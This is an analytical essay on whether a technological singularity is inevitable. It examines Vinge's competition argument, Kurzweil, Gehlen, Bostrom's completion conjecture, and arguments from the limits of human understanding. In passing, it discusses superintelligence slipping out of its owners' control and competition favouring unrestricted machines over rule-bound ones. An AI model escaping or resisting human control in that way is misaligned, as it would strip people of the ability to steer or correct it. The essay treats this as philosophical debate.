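# Is the technological singularity inevitable? The arguments from human nature and the limits of understanding

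## What a singularity is, and what it means to call it inevitable

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. Most accounts centre on a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds at virtually all intellectual work. It might be a computer program, though writers have also imagined networks of machines and people, brains wired to computers, and humans with improved biology. Some of these writers think a singularity is likely, others think it is a fantasy, and a few think it is inevitable. The last position is the strongest, and its defenders seldom explain what they mean by "inevitable".

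### Where the idea comes from

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. Von Neumann said the acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people had known them, but his remark was not about thinking machines.

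In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, it could design better machines than itself. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which each generation of machines builds a more capable one.

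Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name. The earliest use recorded under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. It compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and said that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, made the case at length and differed from von Neumann in holding that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The paper also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, partly because humans are competitive. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, tied the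 idea to a general law of exponential technological growth and described the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence.

### Three meanings in one word

By 2007 the term had spread widely, which annoyed people who used it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with advanced AI, separated three schools of thought. The first, accelerating change, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change the near future will bring. The second, the intelligence explosion, is based on the feedback loop Good described. The third, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon and others call the prediction horizon, starts from the idea that people cannot foresee what minds better than their own will do.

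A world could have one of these without the other two. Suppose that in 2060 engineers switch on a machine that outthinks every human strategist, scientist and designer, but that each improvement to it requires a new factory and a decade of experiments, and costs more than the one before. Technology advances no faster than it did in 2050, and there is no intelligence explosion because the machine's improvement is slow and getting slower. Yet people could not predict what the machine would propose next, and might not understand its reasons afterwards, so they would be living beyond a prediction horizon even though growth was fairly ordinary.

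The bold versions of the three ideas conflict. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such minds will leave the future predictable and won't speed up chipmaking. Evidence for a smooth exponential curve therefore doesn't necessarily support an explosion, and may count against one.

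In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) drew on several years of conferences and a collected volume to conclude that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose theory Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the arrival of superintelligence above the earlier appearances of complex systems. It is evidently possible, then, to expect a superintelligence and deny that its arrival would be a singularity.

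*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a discussion between the philosopher and the inventor, describes two versions of the prediction horizon, one fixed at a particular date and one that moves. In the moving version, people see fewer years ahead as progress speeds up, but the horizon also recedes as they advance. Nobody ever reaches the singularity in this version, so it makes little sense to ask whether its arrival is inevitable.

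The term still has no settled meaning. *Technological Singularity* (Harillo Pla, 2026) gives the academic meaning as a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable, which doesn't mention speed. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity, while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, and someone could accept it without believing that Vinge's singularity has happened.

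A 2023 philosophical critique challenges the concept itself with a trilemma. If "singularity" is literal, it has its mathematical meaning of a point where a function grows without bound, as 1/*x* does when *x* approaches zero. Such points appear in theories, for instance as the infinite density at the centre of a black hole, but probably never in nature. If the word is a metaphor for very great and rapid change, believers must rely on curves of past progress, which fit continued exponential growth about as well as they fit S-shaped growth that levels off. If the word is neither, it is nonsense, and so are the predictions that contain it. The critique recommends dropping the concept.

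Few defenders hold the literal view. Vinge, replying to commentators in the late 1990s, agreed that the singularity did not imply that anything became infinite, and called the suggestion of infinity probably the label's greatest weakness. The objection to the metaphorical reading is stronger, but it applies mainly to arguments that extrapolate a trend. Vinge and Good reason from what a superhuman intellect could do, and progress along an S-curve that flattened well above the human level would still produce one. Dropping the word, as the critique recommends, would not settle whether machines will surpass people or whether people could then still steer events, and the critique itself allows that superhuman machines may come.

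### Three senses of "inevitable"

Law-like inevitability is the claim that the singularity will happen whatever anyone does, because a law of history or nature requires it. Kurzweil comes closest to holding this view. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and traces the growth of technology back to a pattern of increasing order that began after the Big Bang. The claim is very hard to defend. A nuclear war that ended industrial civilisation would prevent the singularity, so a believer has to say either that no such war can happen or that the pattern would resume among the survivors.

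Conditional inevitability is the more modest claim that the singularity will happen if technological development continues. The clearest model is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", so long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". The reasoning is that neglecting a line of research only delays it, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the research so easy that a tiny effort suffices, or opens another route to the same capability.

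Bostrom says that the conjecture is not true by definition, and he names two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though other research continues. A lasting, selective refusal to build superintelligence would be an example of the second, so it is circular to use the conjecture to show that such a refusal must fail. The conjecture also covers only which capabilities people will obtain, not how or whether they will use them. Even if people could build a superintelligence, it would not follow that one would transform the world.

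Practical inevitability is the claim that people could in principle prevent the singularity, but no actor or feasible coalition will. It is a claim about motives and politics. The best-known sentence in Vinge's 1993 paper, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", is mostly a claim of this kind, because Vinge supports it by arguing that a law against building such machines would merely leave someone else to build them.

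All three differ from "very probable". A government with a majority of sixty will very probably pass its budget, but thirty-one of its members could vote with the opposition and defeat it. Calling the budget practically inevitable adds the claim that no pressure anyone is in a position to apply will make that many members switch. Probability expresses how confident someone is in an outcome, whereas inevitability concerns which changes in people's behaviour would alter it. The singularity could also be improbable even though the conditional claim was true, if a collapse of civilisation were likely within decades.

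In a 2005 talk, Vinge no longer described the singularity as certain, only as the most likely non-catastrophic future. His web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* also lists a 2007 talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Both talks are consistent with a belief that the singularity was highly probable but not certain.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the wider debate along similar lines, between "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the change as certain. Weak ones, such as Bostrom, treat it as likely. Bostrom makes the outcome depend on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and nobody can guarantee either in advance. Weak sceptics also make long-range predictions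 but draw different curves, such as the S-shaped ones of the forecaster Theodore Modis. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead, or that shorter-term questions should come first.

On this map, only the strong transformationalists claim that the singularity is inevitable. The weak ones assign it a probability, which may be high. The strong sceptics need to show only that nobody is entitled to be sure, not that the singularity will never come. Fisher and Severini therefore put the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who must defend the feasibility of non-biological intelligence, the constancy of long-run historical patterns and continued exponential progress. Strong transformationalists must be certain of all three. These requirements fit Kurzweil's argument better than Good's, because Good's feedback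 loop does not depend on past exponential progress.

### Whether, when and in what form

Calling the singularity inevitable leaves its date open. Vinge did give dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If 2030 passes without a singularity, those dates will have been wrong, but the claim that it will happen could still be true. Waiting can never refute an undated claim, so people learn rather little from it. Suppose that a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a steady 1 percent chance of breaking down each year. It would have about a 63 percent chance of breaking down within a century, and over a long enough time the breakdown would become almost certain. Someone who called the ban's failure inevitable would be nearly right, even though the ban might have delayed superintelligence by several generations.

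Distant outcomes can also be easier to predict than near ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will be at her destination after five. The example works because her destination is known, whereas the parties to the singularity debate disagree about the destination.

An argument that some singularity must come would not settle what form it would take. Vinge listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Eden reduces these to two scenarios, artificial superintelligence and amplified humans, and observes that authors usually present one as a grave threat and the other as a liberation. Vinge thought that even if people could not prevent the event, they would still be free to set its initial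 conditions.

### Four links

The claim that a singularity will happen is easier to test when split into four conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone tries to build it, nobody stops them, and a superintelligence, once it exists, leads to runaway change. If a person gives each condition a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is about 66 percent.

| Link | Chance, given the links above it | Running total |
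|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 90% | 90% |
| It leads to runaway change | 90% | 81% |
| Someone will try to build it | 90% | 73% |
| Nobody will stop them | 90% | 66% |

Four confident answers make a singularity about twice as likely as not, which is short of inevitable. For the total to reach 90 percent, each link would need a probability of about 97.4 percent. The total also cannot exceed the probability of the weakest link, so if there is an even chance that governments would intervene, near-certainty about physics and engineering cannot raise the total above 50 percent.

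The calculation works even if the links are not independent, but only with the condition in the middle column, which is easy to forget. If superintelligence is possible and would transform everything, more people will pursue it because the prize is larger, and more people will want to stop them because the danger is plainer. Splitting the claim up can also mislead if a link is read too narrowly. The philosopher John Searle's argument against machine minds, if sound, would rule out computers that think, but not the improvement of human brains.

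Vinge's doubts in 1993 were almost entirely about whether a singularity was possible. He described a workshop held the year before, where one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another suspected the gap was as much as a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He expressed no comparable doubt about whether anyone would stop the builders. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it, he wrote, progress would continue.

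## The argument from human nature

Vinge (1993) thought human nature would keep people from stopping the builders of the singularity. He called it "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" and of the possibilities in technology. Kurzweil and the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen also made broad claims about human nature and technology, but neither relied on competition.

### Vinge's argument step by step

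Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge had already declared the singularity inevitable in 1983, ten years before he appealed to the human desire for competitive advantage. They call this later argument a "competition explosion" and place it beside the intelligence explosion and the "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster ones.

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

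1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage.
2. People are naturally competitive, so someone will always pursue such an advantage.
3. A law or custom that forbids the advance therefore only ensures that somebody else gets it first.
4. Superhuman intelligence would be a further advance in automation.
5. So if the singularity can happen, it will.

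Vinge does not state the fourth premise, but the argument needs it, and it fits badly with his claim that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A mill owner who buys a better loom gains on rival mills because the loom does what the owner wants. If a superintelligence would not do what its owner wants, it is hard to see what the owner gains, and a government that understood this would have no competitive reason to build one. Vinge could answer that the builders may not understand this, or that they will reach superintelligence through many smaller advances, each profitable and controllable enough. Both answers are plausible, but they add the assumption that people will misjudge the last step or fail to notice it.

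Vinge also used competition to argue that the machines would be dangerous. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely, and others hoped to build rules into the machines. Vinge replied that any rules strict enough to work would leave a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted one.

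If all the premises are true, they establish that a singularity is practically inevitable, but only if it is possible. Vinge described how that condition might fail. He suggested that hardware improvements might begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

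He also left some room for choice. Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he wrote, so people could still influence how the singularity began, although it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. This fits awkwardly with his argument that a ban would fail, because precautions take time, if nothing else, and a rival who skips them should get ahead. The two claims can be reconciled if one builder has a comfortable lead. A ban fails if any party breaks it, but that builder could be careful without anyone else's cooperation. How much freedom people have would then depend on how close the race was.

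### Kurzweil's restless species

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) asks what would remain human if people merged with machines. He answers that they would still have the urge to push past the limits of their bodies and minds, and that this urge defines the species.

If it is human nature to go beyond limits, people would not stop being human by replacing most of their biology. We could also expect that some people will always want to exceed their limits. But they might not succeed, and they might choose one of the many other ways to extend human abilities instead of machine intelligence.

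Kurzweil bases his forecast on accelerating technology, not on this trait. He calls exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process", with technology as a leading example, so in his view the acceleration would continue however people felt about their limits. In a question-and-answer page about the book, he says machines will pass human intelligence because information technology keeps accelerating and because machines can share what they know instantly. The sentence about the restless species is a definition, so it does not prove that a singularity must come.

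### Gehlen's deficient being

Although Gehlen wrote about industrial society, not superintelligence, his theory gives human nature a much larger part in the history of technology. The idea that weakness distinguishes humans from other animals is old, but according to DRZE's *Man as a deficient being*, a German reference page on ethics, Gehlen was the first to make it central to an account of what people are.

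In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957; published in English as *Man in the Age of Technology*, 1980), Gehlen describes humans as naked, unarmed animals with poor senses and unreliable instincts. No environment suits them, so they have to alter whatever environment they find. Some of their tools, such as weapons, replace organs they lack. Others, such as the hammer and the microscope, strengthen organs they have, and others, such as the wheeled cart, save effort. An aeroplane does all three, because it replaces the wings people lack, outperforms anything that flies naturally and saves its passengers the effort of walking.

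Gehlen adopts a scheme from Hermann Schmidt, a German writer on control engineering, that divides the long history of technology into three stages. A person using a hand tool supplies both the force and the thought. With a powered machine, the force comes from outside the body. With an automaton, the thought does too, and Schmidt says technology then reaches its methodical completion. Gehlen could already point to calculating machines that solved differential equations faster and better than people, and he considered a self-steering car technically conceivable. He also quotes Schmidt's claim that any group of people would instinctively repeat the whole process under the same conditions. Gehlen himself writes that humans must strive to extend their power over nature because this is their "law of life".

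This comes close to law-like inevitability. If Gehlen is right, the automation of thought completes a process that began with the first stone tools, and it would happen again if history were rerun. But a machine that spares people mental effort need not surpass them, let alone improve itself. A microscope reveals detail that no unaided eye can see, so one could extend the theory to say that a tool for thinking might think better than any brain. Gehlen himself is cautious, saying that the basic drives explain the overall direction of technology but not any single invention, and that engineers who reproduce the form of a biological control loop are no nearer to making life.

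He also gives an example that is a reason not to infer too much from a human drive. He argues that people are fascinated by things that run by themselves, and that inventors worked on perpetual motion machines for centuries without expecting any practical benefit. Perpetual motion is impossible, so even this strong and lasting fascination could not produce a working machine.

### An old trait and a recent acceleration

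Humans have been competitive, restless and physically weak for as long as the species has existed. Gehlen dates the flint knife to about half a million years ago and says that people had only primitive tools for several hundred thousand years afterward. Traits that were present the whole time cannot by themselves explain why technological progress sped up in the last few centuries.

Gehlen makes the difficulty worse by saying that people satisfied their desire for power over nature with magic for most of the intervening period. They performed rites to bring rain or ensure that spring returned, and this imaginary power was enough for them for tens of thousands of years. Since such rites could satisfy the desire, it does not compel anyone to build a computer.

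The natural reply is that a constant cause can have sudden effects when circumstances change. Gehlen, for example, argues that the slow pace of organic growth limited how fast material culture could expand as long as wood was the main material and animals were a main source of power. Coal and oil removed that limit, and then science, engineering and capitalist industry sped one another up. Vinge, too, cited both competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, so he never claimed that competitiveness was the only cause.

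This is convincing as history, but it shifts much of the explanation from human nature to circumstances. Gehlen calls the modern surge historically unique, and Schmidt's claim covers only groups "under the same conditions". Gehlen mentions that the old high civilisations of South America had complex states and developed religions but no carts or potter's wheels. If the acceleration depends on cheap energy, research budgets and a particular way of organising production, it lasts only while they do, and people have some control over at least the last two. The argument therefore supports inevitability only on the condition that these circumstances persist.

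This weakens Vinge's argument less than Gehlen's. Vinge does not need to explain the Stone Age, because his argument requires only that competitors who already have laboratories and computers will not give up the next advance.

### Fear, cooperation and the least cautious builder

People cooperate with strangers, avoid things that frighten them and treat some acts as taboo, and societies have at times held back from technologies within their reach. These tendencies are part of human nature too, so Vinge's argument works only if competitiveness outweighs them when they conflict.

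Vinge's only reason for expecting frightened governments to press on was, again, competitive advantage. This assumes that the hope of gain is stronger than the fear of destruction, which may be true for a new kind of factory robot. But if a machine might end the human race, a government that holds back from building it is acting in its own interest.

Later in the same paper, while discussing how to amplify human intelligence, Vinge weakened the premise himself. He wrote that millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" make people see competition as deadly, but that much of this deadliness may no longer be necessary, since today's losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A firm or state that expects to survive second place has less reason to take terrible risks to come first. Vinge also thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

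A defender of Vinge can grant all this and reply that preventing superintelligence requires every organisation able to build it to refrain. Suppose that there are twenty such organisations and each has a 95 percent chance of refraining. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refrain is only about 36 percent. The typical organisation's caution hardly matters, because the least cautious one determines the outcome. This seems to me a better argument than Vinge's own because it needs no claim about what most people are like.

 

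The calculation depends on the assumptions that there are twenty capable organisations and that each decides independently. With five organisations, the chance that all refrain rises to about 77 percent. Organisations that inspect and penalise one another also don't decide independently. Gehlen remarks that effective mutual arms control is conceivable only at a very high level of technology, so the progress that makes a dangerous machine possible may also make it easier to police. The idea of a lone defector is also a little misleading, because a large computing project needs investors, engineers and suppliers, and whoever breaks the ban has to persuade them to help.

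### From a whole species to a few firms

Every society has people who want status, so we can predict that people will compete, but not whether they will compete over yachts, cattle or scientific citations. Nor can we predict from human competitiveness whether anyone will build a superintelligence. A small number of firms and governments would make that decision, and a trait that all humans share cannot explain why one of them goes ahead and another does not. Gehlen's theory may even count against explaining modern decisions by ancient drives. *The Material and Cultural Aspects of Technology* attributes to him the thesis that increasingly sophisticated tools have taken humans beyond innate behaviour.

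The defender's strongest reply is to appeal to competition instead of psychology. A company that declines to build the technology may lose customers and investors to one that builds it, and a government with peaceable ministers may still fear a rival's army. On this view, even unambitious people would race if they worked in the wrong institutions. Whether they would depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, which is a matter for game theory. The view may be correct, but it is no longer an argument from human nature, because competition between firms and states is shaped by laws, treaties and forms of ownership, which people can change, though often with great difficulty.

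Fisher and Severini argue that belief in the transformative power of AI itself creates pressure to be first. Two governments have little reason to race if they expect AI to bring slightly better office software, but a strong reason if they believe the winner will dominate the century. Vinge's argument can therefore encourage the behaviour it predicts. A self-fulfilling prediction may still come true, but only while enough people believe it, and beliefs change much faster than human nature.

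### Explaining the belief away

Some critics ask why people believe the conclusion instead of disputing these premises. Viorel Guliciuc, a contributor to Logan and Braga's collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020), holds that the singularity is a pattern people read into noise. This is also an argument from human nature. Looking for patterns helps animals survive, so human brains do it constantly and sometimes find patterns that are not there.

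Guliciuc accuses believers in the singularity of two mistakes. One is apophenia, the habit of seeing connections between unrelated things. He finds it in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which combines very different kinds of change in one curve. He also alleges that Kurzweil selected and adjusted the data to fit. The other mistake is pareidolia, the habit of seeing a familiar shape where there is none, such as a face in tree bark. He finds this in the expectation that advanced AI will resemble a human mind.

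A reviewer of Guliciuc's article objected that exponential growth is not a false pattern in random data. Guliciuc answered that it is only one of several possible kinds of growth and cannot continue indefinitely. That point is reasonable, but fitting the wrong curve to a real trend is bad extrapolation, which is a different mistake from seeing a pattern in random data. Guliciuc also accepted the reviewer's suggestion that he had not shown human-like AI to be impossible, only that accelerating change does not establish its possibility.

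Scholars of religion offer another explanation. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise Geraci's earlier work on "Apocalyptic AI", chiefly the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci finds that these writings share several features with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. They divide the world in two, into mind and body or machine and biology, and they express alienation, in this case from brains that learn slowly and bodies that die. They resolve this alienation through a glorious new world, which humans enter in a transformed state by uploading their minds into machines. The order of events is also similar. In the Christian version, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before it is destroyed and a New Jerusalem is created, and in the technological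 version, a paradise on Earth precedes the overthrow of biological life.

The comparison fits Kurzweil well, and Fisher and Severini list several critics who accuse him of arguing religiously. It fits Vinge less well. Geraci and Robinson mention him only as a secondary contributor, and his 1993 paper offers little comfort, since it says the posthuman era could be "pretty bad" and might include human extinction.

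Even if the comparison were right in every detail, a singularity could still happen. A man who dreams that a bridge will collapse has no good reason to avoid it, but the bridge may still have a cracked girder. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. However, if people would have come to expect a singularity whether or not the evidence favoured it, then the number of believers, including technologists, is not evidence for it. This does not affect Vinge's premises, which a reader can test without knowing why he found them attractive. The same kind of argument could also be made against disbelievers, since a wish for humans to remain special could explain their view just as well.

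### Vinge's later view

In his replies to commentators in the late 1990s, Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". One of those commentators, Yudkowsky, had argued that the singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, which made him wary. He observed that many successful ideologies had benefited from calling something both a "Good Thing" and the "Inevitable Tide of Time", whether or not their claims were true.

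The belief that an outcome is both good and certain to happen is persuasive because being sure of either half makes people less inclined to question the other. Vinge did not treat this as a refutation. He added that both halves are sometimes true, and that the sensible course is to compare events with the scenarios people have imagined.

By then Vinge preferred to regard the singularity as one scenario among several, though one of the likelier ones. He thought self-destruction was quite plausible, because weapons of mass destruction might spread to smaller groups. He also imagined a future in which software limits progress, and invented a rule for it called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", though he did not claim it was true. The rule states that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed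 amount. The novelist David Brin had suggested a further scenario, in which humanity retreats into a more traditional society that discourages dangerous exploration. Vinge expected that some civilisations would fall in such a world, but he did not rule the scenario out, which was a considerable change from his position in 1993.

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recommended working with several scenarios instead of "betting the farm on one vision of the future". He suggested using them for spotting symptoms, taking opportunities and "maybe, preventing the future". In his 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he gave a practical reason for considering the alternatives. Long-term planning is close to pointless if a singularity is coming, but planning more than fifty years ahead could be very valuable if one is not.

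In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to the dates he had given in 1993 and still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future. This is a much weaker claim than saying the singularity will happen, because it compares the singularity only with other non-catastrophic outcomes. Someone who gave catastrophe a 40 percent chance, a singularity 35 percent and various slower futures 25 percent could agree with Vinge and still think a singularity would probably not happen.

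## The argument from the limits of understanding

Even if everybody wanted to prevent a singularity, people might still cause one because they did not understand what they were making. Writers who connect the singularity with the limits of the human mind often treat three arguments as one. The first is that technology keeps growing more complex while the mind does not, so technology must become too complex for us to understand. The second is that people can make things whose effects they cannot imagine and therefore cannot control. The third is that minds greater than ours would be unknowable to us. These arguments rest on different premises, and none shows that a singularity will happen.

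### Complexity that outgrows the mind

Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, gives a recent version of the argument from complexity. People could once pass on everything humanity knew by word of mouth. As knowledge grew, they had to specialise in narrower fields at greater depth, and gaps opened between the fields. Talking to one another helps specialists only somewhat, because much gets lost in communication. Atreides concludes that people have already built systems too complex for them to manage, including even moderately sized cities.

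One of the examples of complexity is the United States tariff schedule, which ran to 4,334 pages in 2022. Another is the Colorado River, where a 1922 agreement led states to allot themselves 15 million acre-feet of water a year, more than the river carries on average. This is a poor example, since the two amounts are easy to compare. The states' unwillingness to give up water seems a likelier explanation for the over-allotment.

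Atreides does not predict a singularity, and instead recommends building artificial general intelligence to help govern. The full inference from complexity to a singularity is a reconstruction:

1. There is a limit to how much complexity people can grasp.
2. The complexity of technology keeps growing.
3. So technology will eventually be more complex than people can grasp.
4. People will then be unable to predict or steer it, which is a singularity.

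The third step looks secure because growth at a steady percentage rate reaches any fixed limit fairly soon. Suppose, for illustration, that technology today has 1 percent of the complexity that people can grasp, and that its complexity grows continuously at 5 percent a year. It would reach the limit after growing a hundredfold, which takes ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 years. Doubling how much people can grasp would delay this by only ln(2)/0.05, or about 14 years, and even a thousandfold improvement would delay it by only about 138 years.

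But the limit may not be fixed. If understanding grows too, only the difference between the two growth rates matters.

| Yearly growth in what people can grasp | Years until technology passes it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92 |
| 2% | 154 |
| 3% | 230 |
| 4% | 461 |
| 5% | never |

Although brains do not improve by 4 percent a year, people also use writing, instruments and computers to understand things, and they divide the work. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that individuals may have a limit on the complexity they can handle but humanity as a whole does not, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. Aircraft manufacturers build working airliners, for example, even though no one at the company knows everything about them. People also deliberately hide complexity from one another. A more elaborate braking system need not make it harder for a driver to learn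 what the brake pedal does.

Atreides would answer that things go wrong in the gaps between specialists, and sometimes they do. The disagreement is about whether tools and organisation can keep pace, and it's hard to settle because nobody has a scale for measuring either rate. The arithmetic shows how the argument works, but it can't be used to predict dates.

If technology does outgrow human understanding, the result is a prediction horizon, the point beyond which people can no longer foresee or follow events. People reach it at different times depending on how much they can understand. With the same invented numbers, a person who can grasp a tenth as much reaches it after 46 years instead of 92. Crossing it does not require a superintelligence. The interactions among tariffs, power grids and financial contracts might become too complex for any human analyst to follow, even if no part of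 the system were intelligent. The numerical example doesn't involve an intelligence explosion either, since complexity grows at 5 percent a year both before and after the crossing. The fourth step of the argument is therefore true only if "singularity" means nothing more than a prediction horizon.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) argues that how a superintelligence appears depends on the observer. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers. Biological humans outside it could at first record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only crude statistical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they saw with intelligence, because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise. The minds inside might notice nothing odd if everything around them had sped up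 equally.

### Improvement without understanding

The argument from complexity also requires technology to keep advancing after people have stopped understanding it, which is not obvious. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake". The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need, and the slower they progress. If something similar happens in technology, its growth would slow as it neared the limit of human understanding, and technology might never pass that limit.

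In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device they do not understand. The experiment involved 140 people in Lille and a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass lay. Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Everyone also answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

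In the 14 chains that passed on settings alone, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154. Average test scores hardly changed, from 4.60 to 4.47 out of ten. In another 14 chains, participants also wrote down a theory for their successor, but this did not noticeably speed up the improvement. People who inherited a theory about one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

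In Lyon, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did rise along with speed (*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, 2021). They had noticed a possible flaw in the Lille paper's test, which they describe in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Each question offered a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. Participants who assumed that each answer would be correct equally often might have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon team wrote two new tests of 24 questions without this option and added a control group that never used the wheel.

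A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They kept the Lille questions but removed the "no difference" answer, and also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.4 from one person to the next over the first four places in the chain, then fell at the fifth, where participants knew that nobody would read their theories. Better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the Lille questions were unrelated to either theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare them, which is a different skill.

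The claim that understanding did not improve in Lille now looks doubtful. The weaker claim, that people can improve a device before they have a correct theory of it, still holds. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* still accepts it and says that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for such improvement.

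The wheel was an easy case, though, because it had only 20,736 possible settings, a clock scored each attempt within about half a minute, and a bad setting did no harm. People can improve a technology without understanding it when they have a quick and reliable score like this, but much technology doesn't provide one. An engineer who changes a national power grid may wait years to learn whether the change was an improvement, and a bad setting can black out a city.

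### Things people can make but not imagine

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956, roughly "the obsolescence of human beings"), the philosopher Günther Anders described a different gap, which he called the Promethean gap. He argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine or feel, and his main example was the nuclear bomb. A bomber crew can kill hundreds of thousands of people, but no crew member can picture or mourn so many deaths. This gap has little to do with complexity, since the physicists who built the bomb understood it very well, and greater intelligence would not have closed the gap.

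Hannah Arendt raised a related worry in *The Human Condition* (1958). She thought people might become permanently unable to think and speak about what they can do, and would then need machines to do their thinking for them. If know-how and thought separated for good, she wrote, people would become the "helpless slaves" of their know-how. She also argued that action among other people is inherently unpredictable, because each act sets off responses that the actor cannot foresee. Scientists, she argued, had begun to start similarly unpredictable processes in nature.

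Neither of them argued that a superintelligence must come, so an argument for inevitability based on their work is another reconstruction. Its premises would be that people will build machines whose effects they cannot imagine, and that nobody can control something whose effects they cannot imagine. Its conclusion would be that nobody will be able to control those machines.

The second premise is too strong. A health minister cannot picture a million deaths any better than Anders's bomber crew could, but she can see that one million is fewer than two million and buy a vaccine on that basis. No government has imagined a nuclear war in Anders's full sense, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treaties, telephone lines between capitals and rules about who may order a nuclear strike explain some of that record, though luck may also explain some of it. Anders did not regard the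 gap as hopeless, and called for exercises to stretch the moral imagination. Arendt thought that people could limit the unpredictability of action by making and keeping promises.

Anders's idea is more useful as a supplement to Vinge's argument from competition, which does not easily explain why frightened governments would continue. Anders suggests that governments may never become frightened, or not frightened enough to stop, because people cannot properly fear what they cannot imagine. This makes practical inevitability more plausible, but people can try to correct for this tendency if they know about it.

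### The opaque wall

Vinge's argument starts where these two end, when superhuman minds already exist. In his 1993 paper, he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon.
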